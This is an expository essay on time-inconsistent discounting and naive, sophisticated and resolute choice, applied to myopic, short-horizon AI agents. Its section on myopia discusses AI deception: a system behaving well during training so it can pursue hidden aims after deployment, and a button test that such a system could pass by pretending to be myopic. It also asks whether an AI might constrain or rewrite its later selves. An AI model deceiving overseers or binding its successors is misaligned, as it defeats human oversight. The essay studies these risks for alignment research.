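# Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice as models of myopic AI agents

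## Preferences that change with time, and AI agents with short horizons

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when it will no longer prefer its current plan by the time it has to act, even though it has learned nothing new. For example, a smoker resolves to quit after the weekend, but on Monday decides to wait until after the next one. Economists have modelled such people since the 1950s, and philosophers have asked what it would be rational for them to do. The same question arises for artificial agents, especially an AI system that cares only about its current task or the near future, because it may care about different things tomorrow than it does today.

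### Discounting and preference reversal

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the longer one must wait for it. A discount weight measures how much an agent choosing at time k values a reward that arrives at time t. The agent values a whole plan by multiplying each reward by its weight and adding up the results.

Suppose an agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t), so the weight is 1 for today, 1/2 for tomorrow and 1/3 for the day after. This is the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) uses it in an example (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of human abilities). On Monday, an agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between receiving 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 8 to the agent and the 30 is worth 10, so it prefers to wait for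 the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth only 15 because it is still a day away, so the agent takes the 16.

The preference reverses because one extra day of delay cuts a reward's weight by a larger fraction when the reward is closer. Viewed from Monday, moving a reward from Tuesday to Wednesday cuts its weight from 1/2 to 1/3, a loss of a third. Reducing 30 by a third leaves 20, which is still more than 16. Viewed from Tuesday, the same move cuts the weight from 1 to 1/2, and half of 30 is 15, which is less than 16. People behave like this too. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites experimental work on people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, a month later, would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

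Exponential discounting, the standard form in economics, reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of delay. The weight on a reward t days away is δᵗ, where δ is a fixed number between zero and one. With δ at 0.6, the agent values the 16 and the 30 at 9.6 and 10.8 on Monday, and at 16 and 18 on Tuesday, so it plans to wait for the 30 and does. With δ at 0.5, the values are 8 and 7.5 on Monday, and 16 and 15 on Tuesday, so it plans to take the 16 and does. An exponential discounter can be very impatient, but its preference between the two rewards never reverses as they get closer. A reward X one period away beats a reward Y two periods away if δX > δ²Y. One period later, X beats Y if X > δY, which is the same condition divided by δ.

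Miller and Yampolskiy argue that rationality does not require exponential discounting. Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that the assumptions behind it were arbitrary. Economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete, reflexive and transitive and it picks what it most prefers. An agent can meet these conditions on both Monday and Tuesday while wanting different things on the two days. Someone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, but only because of the market, and they need not discount things that aren't traded in the same way.

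Miller and Yampolskiy go further and claim that an AGI whose preferences emerged unpredictably from its code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, since most possible discount functions are. This argument is weaker because it counts mathematical forms, and there is no reason to think that training is equally likely to produce each one. Limited horizons are a more definite source of inconsistency in AI systems, though only some of them cause it.

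### Successive selves

The agent on Monday and the agent on Tuesday disagree about what to do on Tuesday, so it is natural to treat them as different selves. A self here is the agent at one time or in one episode, regarded as a separate decision-maker with its own preferences. Strotz (1955) uses this idea throughout *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the paper from which most later work on the problem descends. He wrote that the "individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and held that a man may rationally drop yesterday's plan because today he is "a different person with a new discount function", which is the old function shifted forward in time.

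Strotz compared these individuals to a family of brothers, each of whom cares about the others to differing degrees. Each year the eldest divides the income of an estate among them and then dies, and the next brother divides it according to his own affections. The current eldest can foresee this, so he might put the estate in an irrevocable trust or give his favourites more while he still controls the income. None of the brothers is confused, and wanting different things doesn't make any of them irrational. Miller and Yampolskiy make the same point by quoting the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a person's history as a "succession of separate selves" whose preferences may be incompatible.

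The economist Thomas Schelling described the conflict as if it were between only two selves. *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (Schelling 1978) collects tricks people use to manage themselves, such as putting the alarm clock across the room, carrying no cigarettes, or having their jaws wired shut to lose weight. In these examples, a "straight" self is in command most of the time, but a wayward self can spoil the plan with only occasional control. In a 1982 lecture, printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he again described people who act as if two selves were alternately in command, but he declined to say whether there really are two.

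With machines too, talk of selves is best read as a way of keeping track of which self's preferences govern which choice. It need not imply several minds inside one computer. Strotz's version fits an AI system better than Schelling's does, because Schelling's two selves take turns and each can expect to be back in charge before long, whereas the self that acts at the fifth step of a task acts only once.

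Such a succession of selves can choose in three ways. Naive choice means following the plan that now looks best, falsely assuming that later selves will carry it out. Sophisticated choice means correctly predicting what later selves will do and choosing the best action given that. Resolute choice means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it, even though the present self would otherwise choose differently.

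In the Monday example, the naive agent plans to wait for the 30 but then takes the 16. The sophisticated agent knows on Monday that it will take the 16, and if it can, it may use self-binding, which is any act by which an earlier self removes, penalises or rewrites the choices of later selves. The resolute agent waits until Wednesday because it decided to on Monday. Economists supplied the first two categories. The defenders of the third are mainly philosophers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) names Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen.

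That entry also limits its subject to agents with large, ongoing concerns that their own choices serve badly, such as someone who wants a decent retirement but keeps spending the contributions. According to the entry, inconsistency may simply be inevitable for an agent so fragmented over time that it has no such concerns. This limit matters for AI because it is much less clear than in the saver's case whether a short-horizon AI has any lasting interest that its successive choices could undermine.

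### Episodes, and why a developer might want a myopic AI

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts, and the training process scores the result with a number called the reward, then adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The interaction is usually divided into episodes, which are bounded stretches such as one game of chess or one programming assignment. After each episode, the process totals the reward and the task ends or restarts. In the standard set-up, nothing the system does in one episode affects its reward in the next.

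The reason for wanting an AI that ignores everything after its episode is to prevent deception. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay on AI alignment, suggests viewing deception as a sacrifice of reward now for reward later. If a system has aims its developers would reject and acts on them during training, the developers will notice and change it. If it behaves well during training, it may be deployed and pursue its aims afterwards. A system that places no value on the period after deployment has no reason to make this sacrifice.

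The essay turns this into a test in which an agent can press a button that gives it +1 reward in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that maximises reward within the present episode presses the button, while one that looks further ahead gives up the 1 to avoid losing the 10. Pressing is the reassuring result, even though it loses reward overall, because an agent that holds back is trading the present for the future, and deception requires the same trade. The essay also considers an AI whose only aim is to imitate what a human would do. A far-sighted imitator might give the human an oversimplified plan, because a human who follows a simple plan is easier to imitate later, but a short-sighted imitator has no reason to do this.

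Myopia does not make a system safe in other respects. A myopic system can still be incompetent. For example, an imitator that watches someone buy paperclips could conclude that humans want as many paperclips as possible and act accordingly. Myopia also does not determine what the system wants within the episode. According to the essay, an agent could myopically pursue the goal of leaving the button alone, and so behave exactly like the far-sighted agent that the test is meant to catch.

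One commenter on the essay objected to the button itself. The commenter found it very weird that an action could change the reward of a later episode, and did not even see the agent in the next episode as the same agent. Someone replied that breaking the independence of episodes reveals a concern for the future that would otherwise stay hidden. The reply is right about testing, but the objection has some merit because it takes the idea of successive selves to its limit, where two selves run on the same program and may have no goal in common.

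### Short-term training and short-term preferences

All of this assumes that the system has short-term preferences, which training that rewards only short-term results does not guarantee. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes "myopic training" from "myopic cognition", and likewise distinguishes reward, which the training environment provides, from utility, which is whatever the system is internally trying to maximise.

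Two imaginary systems illustrate the gap. The first wants only a high score in this episode. The second wants something next year, and has worked out that a high score now will keep the developers from altering it. Both aim for the same score by the same means, so a training process that responds only to behaviour within the episode has no basis for selecting the first over the second. According to the essay, it is unclear precisely what myopic cognition is. One commenter judged that producing it through behavioural incentives alone would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, without a better understanding of what kinds of system training tends to favour.

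A system's short-term preferences can take two forms, and an observation of Strotz's helps to separate them. He asked why he might look forward to champagne on 26 September. If the reason is that the date is a certain distance away, the weight he gives it will change as the date approaches, but if the reason is that it is his birthday, the weight will stay the same.

A horizon can likewise be fixed to a calendar date, or it can move with the agent. Each self of a fixed-episode agent cares about all reward up to the end of its own episode and none after it. In a ten-step episode, the self at step 4 cares about steps 4 to 10, the self at step 9 cares about steps 9 and 10, and they agree on how those last two steps compare. Each self of a moving-horizon agent cares about H steps, starting with the current one, so the window slides forward as the agent acts. If H is 3, the self at step 4 cares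 about steps 4 to 6, and the self at step 5 cares about steps 5 to 7. The first gives no value to a reward at step 7, while the second values it in full.

Lattimore and Hutter call the corresponding weights "fixed lifetime" and "constant horizon", and show that only fixed-lifetime weights are time-consistent. A developer who asks for "a myopic AI" could get either kind.

### Two selves and three outcomes

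Lattimore and Hutter also give an example of conflict small enough to work through by hand. Rewards can arrive at three times. Self 1 chooses at time 1 and weights rewards at times 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. Self 2 chooses at time 2 and weights rewards at times 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. Time 1 has passed by then, so its weight can't affect self 2's choice.

Self 1 moves first. It can stop, which yields a reward of 4 immediately and nothing afterwards, or continue, which yields 1 immediately and passes the decision to self 2. Self 2 then chooses between an early reward (3 at time 2 and nothing at time 3) and a late one (1 at time 2 and 3 at time 3).

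| Outcome | Rewards at times 1, 2, 3 | Value to self 1 | Value to self 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Continue, early reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, late reward | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

Each value is a weighted sum. For example, the late reward is worth 2×1 + 1×1 + 2×3 = 9 to self 1 and 3×1 + 1×3 = 6 to self 2. Lattimore and Hutter give the values for self 1, and those for self 2 follow from their weights. The weights are artificial. Self 1 counts time 3 twice as heavily as time 2, which neither hyperbolic discounting nor a sliding window would produce, and self 2 counts time 2 three times as heavily as time 3. The example does provide a clear disagreement, since each self has a different favourite among the three outcomes and neither controls the result alone.

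A person in self 1's position has a limited set of tools. Strotz pointed to savings plans and promises with a penalty attached, and Schelling to putting the alarm clock across the room. People generally cannot change what their later selves will want, and Miller and Yampolskiy suggest this is why they could find no earlier models of time-inconsistent agents that rewrite their own preferences to make them consistent. Software may not face that limit. Suppose an AI system with a short horizon comes to understand that it is one in a line of selves, that the next may want something else, and that it has some power over what the next one can do or will want. Would it have any reason to use that power, and if so, what would it do?

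## When an earlier self has a stake in later choices

An earlier self has a stake in a later choice if that choice can change how good the outcome is by the earlier self's preferences. Without a stake, it is indifferent and has no reason to control the later self. If it does have a stake, it has a reason to interfere only when it expects the later self to choose badly by those preferences. Conflict therefore requires both a stake and a later self that ranks the options differently. For an agent that values plans by adding up weighted rewards, the discount weights determine whether these two conditions hold.

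### The discount matrix

The usual model in economics gives an agent one list of weights, which depend only on how far away a reward is. Lattimore and Hutter drop this restriction and let each self have its own list. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the self at time k gives to a reward at time t, and r(t) for the reward itself. Self k then values a plan at

d(k, k)·r(k) + d(k, k+1)·r(k+1) + d(k, k+2)·r(k+2) + …

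The discount matrix is the table of all these weights, with one column for each self. The sum starts at time k because no choice can change the rewards received before then.

Only the ratios between a self's weights affect how it ranks plans. Doubling every weight would double the value of every plan and leave the ranking unchanged. We can therefore check whether two selves agree by comparing the ratios between their weights over the dates still ahead of both.

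Separate lists also allow an agent's patience to change with age, which a single list that slides forward with the agent cannot represent. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), an expanded version of the earlier paper, gives the example of children, who plan a few months or at most years ahead, and adults, who think about retirement.

### The condition for agreement

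In this framework an agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, its selves agree on the best plan for the choices still to come. According to Theorem 13 in both papers, an agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each time k, there is a number α such that d(k, t) = α·d(1, t) for every t from k onwards. The 2013 version requires α to be greater than zero. Each self must therefore weight the remaining times in the same proportions as the first self does.

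One half of the proof is immediate, because rescaling a self's weights never changes how it ranks plans. For the other half, suppose the agent can choose between a reward of r at an early date and a reward of 1 at a later date. A self prefers the early reward if r is greater than its weight on the later date divided by its weight on the early one, so this ratio is its threshold for r. If two selves' weights are not proportional, their thresholds differ for some pair of dates, and they disagree about which reward to choose when r is halfway between the thresholds.

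The hyperbolic agent that chose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday fits this pattern. Its threshold is 2/3 on Monday (1/3 divided by 1/2) but only 1/2 on Tuesday. The ratio of 16 to 30 is about 0.53, which lies between the two thresholds, so the agent prefers to wait on Monday but takes the 16 on Tuesday. If the early reward were 14, it would prefer to wait on both days, and if it were 21, it would prefer the early reward on both days. Inconsistent weights therefore cause a reversal only when the ratio of the rewards falls between the two thresholds.

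The theorem also implies that a designer can make an agent consistent by choosing any list of weights for calendar dates and giving it to every self. The weights don't have to fall smoothly, or fall at all. One of Lattimore and Hutter's examples is power discounting, which gives time t a weight of t raised to a negative power. If the weight is 1/t², the self at time 10 gives a reward ten steps away a quarter of the weight it gives an immediate one, while the self at time 100 gives it 83%. The agent becomes much more far-sighted as it ages, yet it never abandons a plan, because all its selves use the same weights.

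*Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) reports a simulation of geometric (exponential), hyperbolic and power discounting. The researchers added adjustable discount functions to AIXIjs, a platform for simulating general reinforcement learning agents, and found that an informed agent in a simple environment behaved as the theory predicts. The researchers chose the discount weights themselves, so the simulation confirms the mathematics but doesn't show which weights a system would acquire through training.

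Theorem 13 covers only agents that add up weighted rewards, but preferences can be time-inconsistent for other reasons. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, describe a gambler who plans to keep playing after a win and stop after a loss, but does the opposite once in the casino. This happens because the gambler distorts probabilities, which would not show up in the discount weights.

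### Why exponential discounting is special

Exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind when the weights are sliding, meaning that they depend only on the delay between the choice and the reward. Strotz proved this for a consumer in continuous time, and Theorem 13 gives a short proof for discrete time steps. Economists often state the result without this condition, but power discounting is also time-consistent.

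If the weights slide, self 2 gives time t+1 the weight that self 1 gives time t, since each is looking the same distance ahead:

d(2, t+1) = d(1, t)

If the agent is also consistent, self 2's weight on time t+1 is a rescaled copy of self 1's weight on that same date:

d(2, t+1) = α·d(1, t+1)

Together these give d(1, t) = α·d(1, t+1), so each weight is 1/α times the previous one. This is exponential discounting with δ = 1/α.

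Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a period. The best plan spreads it so that the satisfaction from a little more consumption, multiplied by the discount weight, is the same at every date. When the consumer replans, the weights have shifted, and the old plan still meets this condition only if the weights fall at a constant proportional rate. Strotz called this the "harmony case". He explained that in this case someone deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 would make the same division in 1957, because the relative importance of the two years has not changed.

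The selves must also share the same δ, because selves that all discount exponentially can still disagree if their discount factors differ. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents that discount exponentially at every step but use a different factor each time, and it treats them as having a different objective at each step. For example, an agent with δ at 0.6 on Monday plans to wait for the 30, but if δ has dropped to 0.5 by Tuesday, it takes the 16.

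### Three agents with limited horizons

A limited horizon can take three forms, and the table gives the weights each produces over six time steps. The single-lifetime agent cares about everything up to step 6. The moving-horizon agent cares about the current step and the next two. The fixed-episode agent works through two episodes of three steps each. A dash marks a reward that has already arrived.

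| Self choosing at | Single lifetime | Moving horizon | Fixed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| Step 2 | – 1 1 1 1 1 | – 1 1 1 0 0 | – 1 1 0 0 0 |
| Step 3 | – – 1 1 1 1 | – – 1 1 1 0 | – – 1 0 0 0 |
| Step 4 | – – – 1 1 1 | – – – 1 1 1 | – – – 1 1 1 |

The single-lifetime agent passes the test with α equal to 1, because its selves give every remaining date the same weight. It would pass whatever the length of its lifetime. It would also pass if its selves discounted exponentially within the lifetime, provided that they all used the same discount factor.

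The moving-horizon agent fails at the first step. Self 1 weights steps 2, 3 and 4 by 1, 1 and 0, while self 2 weights them by 1, 1 and 1, and no rescaling makes these weights match. Suppose self 2 must choose between a reward of 1 at step 3 and a reward of 2 at step 4. Self 1 values these at 1 and 0, so it wants the earlier reward. Self 2 values them at 1 and 2, so it takes the later one, which is worth nothing to self 1. Self 1 therefore has a stake in the choice and a reason to constrain self 2.

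An earlier self's stake in later choices is temporary. With a horizon of H steps, only the choices of the next H−1 selves can affect the later rewards that a self counts. If H is 3, self 1 has a stake in what selves 2 and 3 do but not in what self 4 does. Each new choice by a moving-horizon agent falls within the horizons of the H−1 selves before it, so there continue to be earlier selves with a stake in what the agent does.

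The selves of the fixed-episode agent have a stake in each other's choices within the episode, but their preferences don't conflict. Given the same choice at step 2, selves 1 and 2 both prefer the reward of 1 at step 3, because the reward at step 4 falls in the next episode and they value it at zero. If the episode lasted until step 4, both would prefer the reward of 2.

The two short-horizon agents have identical weights at step 1 and again at step 4, so a developer who tested their trade-offs only at those steps could not tell them apart. The developer could distinguish them by repeating the question about the same dates at a later step within the episode, which would show whether the horizon had moved.

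Experiments on people show that a single round of questions can miss time inconsistency. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguished time-consistent choices, which stay the same as time passes, from stationary choices, where delaying both rewards equally does not change which one the person prefers today. At least half of the subjects were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences, so questions asked only once would not have revealed their inconsistency.

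The missing assumption is invariance, which requires a person's preferences about rewards at given delays to stay the same over time, whereas consistency requires this of their preferences about rewards on given dates. Discussing Halevy's result, the philosopher Schwarz gives an example in which someone's preferences about drinking wine violate stationarity even though they and their future self agree about whether wine on day 10 is better than no wine. A moving-horizon agent is invariant but inconsistent, while an agent with one fixed deadline is consistent but not invariant.

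### Indifference at the episode boundary

The fixed-episode agent also fails Theorem 13's condition, but only at the boundary between episodes. Self 1 gives steps 4, 5 and 6 a weight of 0 each, while self 4 gives them a weight of 1 each. No positive α scales the first set of weights to the second, so this agent is inconsistent under the theorem, like the moving-horizon agent.

Lattimore and Hutter discuss a single fixed lifetime, not an agent that passes through many episodes, so the following is an inference from their definitions. A choice at step 4 can affect rewards only from step 4 onwards. Self 1 gives all of those rewards zero weight, so it values every option open to self 4 equally. It has no stake in the choice unless a later event, such as a retroactive change to its score, can still affect self 1. The same is true of every self in an earlier episode and every choice in a later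 one.

Whether this indifference counts as inconsistency depends on how one treats ties. Definition 12 in Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper compares one best policy for each self, where a policy is a plan that gives an action for every possible history. If several policies are equally good, "some arbitrary rule" selects one, and whether the fixed-episode agent counts as consistent then depends on that rule. If self 1's plan for the second episode contains the actions that self 4 will want, the plan stays the same at the episode boundary. Otherwise it changes there, though self 1 is no worse off. Hu and Zhou likewise call preferences time-inconsistent if the best plans made at two times differ in any later action.

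The 2013 paper removes the ambiguity by comparing each self's set of best policies. Self 1's set includes every possible way of behaving in the second episode, while self 4's includes only the ways that earn the most reward there. The sets differ, so the agent is inconsistent by definition. The first step of Lattimore and Hutter's revised proof relies on this kind of case. The agent chooses between nothing and a reward of 1 at a date that one self values and another does not. The first self strictly prefers the reward and the other is indifferent, which the proof counts as inconsistency.

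This convention is reasonable for a theorem about whether selves have the same preferences, but it gives two very different situations the same label. Self 1 would give something up to change self 2's choice in the moving-horizon case, but would give up nothing to change self 4's choice in the fixed-episode case. The theorem's classification is therefore not enough to determine whether an agent has a motive for self-binding, which also depends on whether the earlier self still gives any weight to the rewards at issue.

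An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.001 cares very little about tomorrow, but it ranks tomorrow's options exactly as its later self will. If δ is zero, it has no preference among them. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls agents with a discount rate of zero "time-limited myopic". Such an agent can equally be described as having a moving horizon of one step or episodes of one step, because its selves' concerns never overlap. Moving-horizon and episodic agents differ only when a self cares about at least one step beyond the present.

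Self 4 may care what self 1 did even though self 1 is indifferent. In the button test, self 1 presses the button to gain 1, and self 4 loses 10. Their interests clash, but self 4 cannot undo the press. Definition 12 does not count this as inconsistency because it compares the selves only on choices that still lie ahead of both.

Indifference also doesn't protect later selves. An indifferent self has no reason either to interfere with them or to leave them alone, so any slight preference about the future that its weights fail to capture could determine whether it interferes. The inference applies only to an agent whose preferences really end with the episode.

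### Myopia and episodes

Discussions of myopia in AI alignment use a table much like the discount matrix, called a "generalized objective", which specifies how much weight each reward gets in each decision. The objective is myopic if these weights depend on which decision the agent is making. As with Theorem 13, weights that differ only by rescaling should count as the same, because otherwise every exponential discounter would be myopic.

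This definition of "myopic" is some way from the everyday one. An exponential discounter is not myopic, however impatient it is, because all its selves share one objective. A hyperbolic discounter is myopic even if it gives noticeable weight to rewards a century away. The fixed-episode and moving-horizon agents are both myopic, so this definition, like Theorem 13, does not distinguish indifference from conflict. The selves of a myopic agent may also fail to reach outcomes that all of them would prefer, which is one argument for merging them.

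Myopia is also different from training in episodes. When nothing carries over between episodes, an agent gains nothing by looking past the end of the current one. But an agent can be myopic even in a single unbroken stream of experience. For example, a system might try to predict each next item as accurately as possible without trying to maximise its accuracy over the whole stream. If a bad prediction now would make later items easier to predict, this system would still predict the current item as accurately as it could.

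Episodes normally limit both the past an agent can draw on and the future it cares about. Myopia limits only how far ahead an agent cares, which is independent of how far back it remembers. Giving a fixed-episode system a record of its earlier episodes would therefore let it learn what its previous selves did without giving it a stake in what its later selves will do.

A table of weights also doesn't specify how an agent may pursue the rewards it counts. A predictor that gives weight only to the reward for its next prediction might make a self-fulfilling prediction. Restricting the weights on later steps wouldn't prevent this, because the predictor would earn its full reward in the current step.

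### The cost of being slightly inconsistent

Theorem 13 gives only a yes-or-no answer, but a rounding error in an exponential discounter's weights is surely less serious than a horizon that moves at every step. To measure the difference, Lattimore and Hutter define the first self's regret as the value of its best plan minus the value of what happens when each self in turn follows the plan it likes best. Both values are calculated with the first self's weights.

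Their Theorem 15 limits this regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The limit is the sum of the changes in the weights on future dates from each self to the next, counted until the first self has nothing left to gain or lose, plus a small allowance for agents whose concern for the future never quite reaches zero. Small changes in the weights can therefore cause only a small regret. The limit can't be made much lower, because in some environments the regret almost reaches it.

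The 2013 paper applies the theorem to an agent that weights rewards consistently but can compute only N steps ahead. This cutoff makes it a kind of moving-horizon agent, because each self takes account of one date that the previous self ignored. The larger N is, the less weight that added date has. If the weight on time t is 0.9ᵗ and N is 50, the regret is at most about 0.05, while the total value could be as high as 9. If N is 10, the regret is at most about 2, and the total value could be as high as 6.

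A fixed-episode agent has no regret by this measure, because its selves agree until the end of the episode and the first self places no value on what happens afterwards. Theorem 15's limit doesn't show this, because it counts the jump in weights at the boundary as though it could cause regret.

The limit does not rule out a total loss for a moving-horizon agent that gives full weight to every step in its window. At each step, one new date enters the window and its weight rises from 0 to 1. Over the H steps that the first self cares about, these changes add up to H, which is also the most reward that self could receive, so the theorem allows it to lose everything. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs which search a fixed number of moves ahead seldom run into serious trouble, presumably because most strategic games lack the reward structure that would cause it. They also construct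 an environment in which an agent with a two-step horizon puts off collecting a reward forever and receives nothing.

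## Naive replanning

The agent that puts off its reward forever follows a simple policy. At each step it computes the plan that is best by its current weights, takes the first action and discards the rest. At the next step it plans again, using the weights of its current self. This is the exact form of naive choice. Lattimore and Hutter call it the "mixed policy", since each action may come from a different self's best plan, and they expect it from an agent that believes, perhaps wrongly, that it is time-consistent.

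Replanning is harmless when the agent's successive selves agree, as a fixed-episode agent's do within an episode. When they disagree, the naive agent overvalues plans that depend on its later selves' cooperation.

In the two-self example, a naive self 1 values stopping at 8 and the late reward at 9, so it continues in the hope of getting the late reward. Self 2 then takes the early reward, and self 1 ends with 5. That is 4 less than self 1 planned for, but the plan was unachievable because self 2 would prefer the early reward. The avoidable loss is 3, because self 1 could have got 8 by stopping.

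### Postponing a reward forever

In Lattimore and Hutter's postponement environment, the agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or stop and receive a single reward. The reward for stopping at step n is n/(n+1), so it is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3.

Suppose the agent cares only about the current step and the next one. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it waits, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. The gain from waiting shrinks from 1/6 at step 1 to 1/132 at step 10 but never reaches zero. The agent therefore always plans to stop at the next step, never stops, and earns nothing.

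A longer window doesn't help. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead plans to stop at the last step it can see, but its window moves forward with every step, so it never stops. An agent that cares only about the current step takes the 1/2 immediately and does better than an agent with a two-step or 100-step window. A fixed-episode agent with ten steps waits until step 10 and collects 10/11. An exponential discounter also stops eventually. With δ = 0.9, it plans from the beginning to stop at step 3, and it does. Even an agent with the two-step window would stop by step 2 if it predicted its later choices correctly.

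*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides et al., 2017) reports similar behaviour in a simulation. The agent could collect a reward of 4 at every step, or give that up for six steps to reach a reward of 1,000. It searched up to ten steps ahead and made a new plan at each step. At one setting of hyperbolic discounting, the agent always planned to collect the 4 once more and then set off for the 1,000, so it never set off. Over 200 steps it earned 792, while going for the large reward every time would have earned 33,000.

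The researchers detected the inconsistency by comparing each action with the plan from the previous step. An agent that discards its plans cannot make this comparison, so it can repeat the mistake 200 times without detecting it.

The simulation provides little evidence about how common the problem is, since only one of the eleven hyperbolic settings produced it. Even that result is a little puzzling, because under the published formula, setting off immediately should have been worth roughly 100 to the agent and setting off one step later roughly 90. Errors in the agent's approximate search may have contributed.

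### Present bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), compare naive and sophisticated people using a simpler kind of discounting, which Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968. If u(t) is how good or bad things are at time t, the self at time t values a plan at

u(t) + β·[δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …]

Here δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor, and β further reduces the weight of everything in the future by the same proportion. Discounting is exponential when β is 1, and the agent is present-biased when β is less than 1. This model is called beta-delta, or quasi-hyperbolic, discounting.

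If β is 1/2 and δ is 1, the agent gives today a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 1/2. On Monday it weights Tuesday and Wednesday equally, but on Tuesday it weights Tuesday twice as heavily as Wednesday. Its preferences on Monday can therefore conflict with its preferences on Tuesday.

O'Donoghue and Rabin use these values in two examples. In the first, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses, so only the value of the missed film matters.

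In week 1 the naive person compares a loss of 3 from writing the report now with a loss of 5 from writing it next week, which counts as only 2.5, and goes to the cinema. In week 2 the comparison is 5 against 4, and in week 3 it is 8 against 6.5. Each time the person expects to write the report the following week, but keeps delaying until week 4 and misses the best film.

The sophisticated person reasons backwards from the deadline. In week 3 they would postpone, because 6.5 is less than 8. Postponing in week 2 would therefore mean writing in week 4, a loss that counts as 6.5, so in week 2 they would rather accept a loss of 5 and finish. Knowing this, they can safely go to the cinema in week 1.

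In the second example, someone has one free ticket to use on one of the same four Saturdays, and the films are now immediate rewards of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The naive person skips the first two films because the delayed 13 counts as 6.5, but takes the 8 in week 3 because it is worth more than that. The sophisticated person foresees that they would take the 8 in week 3, so waiting in week 2 is worth only 4 and they would take the 5. Waiting in week 1 is then worth only 2.5, so they take the 3.

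| Person | Report: week written and cost | Ticket: week used and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent (β = 1) | Week 1, cost 3 | Week 4, reward 13 |
| Naive | Week 4, cost 13 | Week 3, reward 8 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2, cost 5 | Week 1, reward 3 |

### When foresight helps and when it hurts

Foresight lowers the report-writer's total cost by 8 but raises the ticket-holder's by 5. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) gives naive and sophisticated agents the same present bias, so both minimise the same weighted sum of present and future costs. The sophisticated agent differs only in being realistic about what its later selves will do. This realism can make giving in look worse, because the agent sees where the delay will lead, or make holding out look pointless.

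O'Donoghue and Rabin state this as a general rule: foresight helps if expecting to misbehave later makes misbehaving now seem worse, and hurts if it makes misbehaving now seem less bad. The rule doesn't always favour naivety when rewards are immediate. In another of their examples, the rewards are 6, 11 and 21 over three periods, and β is again 1/2. If they can collect only one reward, a sophisticated person takes the 6 and a naive person takes the 11. If they must collect two, with at most one per period, the sophisticated person takes the 11 and the 21, while the naive person takes the 6 and the 11. In the second case, skipping the first reward binds a person to taking both of the others, and only the sophisticated person sees a use for this.

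A slight bias can also cause large losses when it leads to repeated delay. Suppose β is 0.9 and the cost of a task that must eventually be done rises by 10% each period. A naive agent then weighs next period's cost at 0.99 of today's, so it always postpones. After 50 postponements, the cost is about 117 times the original. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when costs are immediate and have an upper limit, a small bias can cause severe losses only for naive people, because sophisticated people know how long a delay will last and decide on the whole delay at once. When rewards are immediate, a small bias can cause severe losses only for sophisticated people, because expecting to give in later gives them a reason to give in sooner. Predicting its own behavior better therefore does not necessarily help a short-horizon AI get what it wants, even by its own standards.

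### Planners without a self-model

The best argument for the naive model is that it describes existing programs. A receding-horizon planner searches a certain number of steps ahead, acts, then searches again from the new position. Many game-playing programs do this, and the search needs only the current discount weights and a model of the environment. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a sophisticated agent must also know exactly how it is inconsistent, which means knowing the discount weights of every later self.

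Predicting the choices of later selves is especially demanding when the horizon moves. If the window is three steps long, a naive agent at step 1 only has to consider steps 1 to 3. An agent that predicts self 2's choice must also consider step 4, because self 2 cares about it. But self 2's choice may depend on self 3's, and self 3 cares about step 5. Unless the task ends, this chain of predictions continues indefinitely, so an agent that cares about only three steps may have to reason about many more.

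A naive agent expects its later selves to agree with it, so it sees no reason to constrain them. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that offering naive people a way to commit themselves never changes what they do, as long as they don't bind themselves when indifferent. A naive moving-horizon AI therefore has a stake in its later selves' choices but would leave them unconstrained, only because it wrongly expects them to agree with it.

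Naive planning can persist in software if it rarely causes trouble. Lattimore and Hutter remark that it seldom does in game-playing programs, but this is an impression about zero-sum games, which usually don't reward endless delay. Naive planning may cause more trouble in open-ended work. For example, a system that could always improve a document slightly with one more revision would face something close to the postponement environment.

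### One program for both agents

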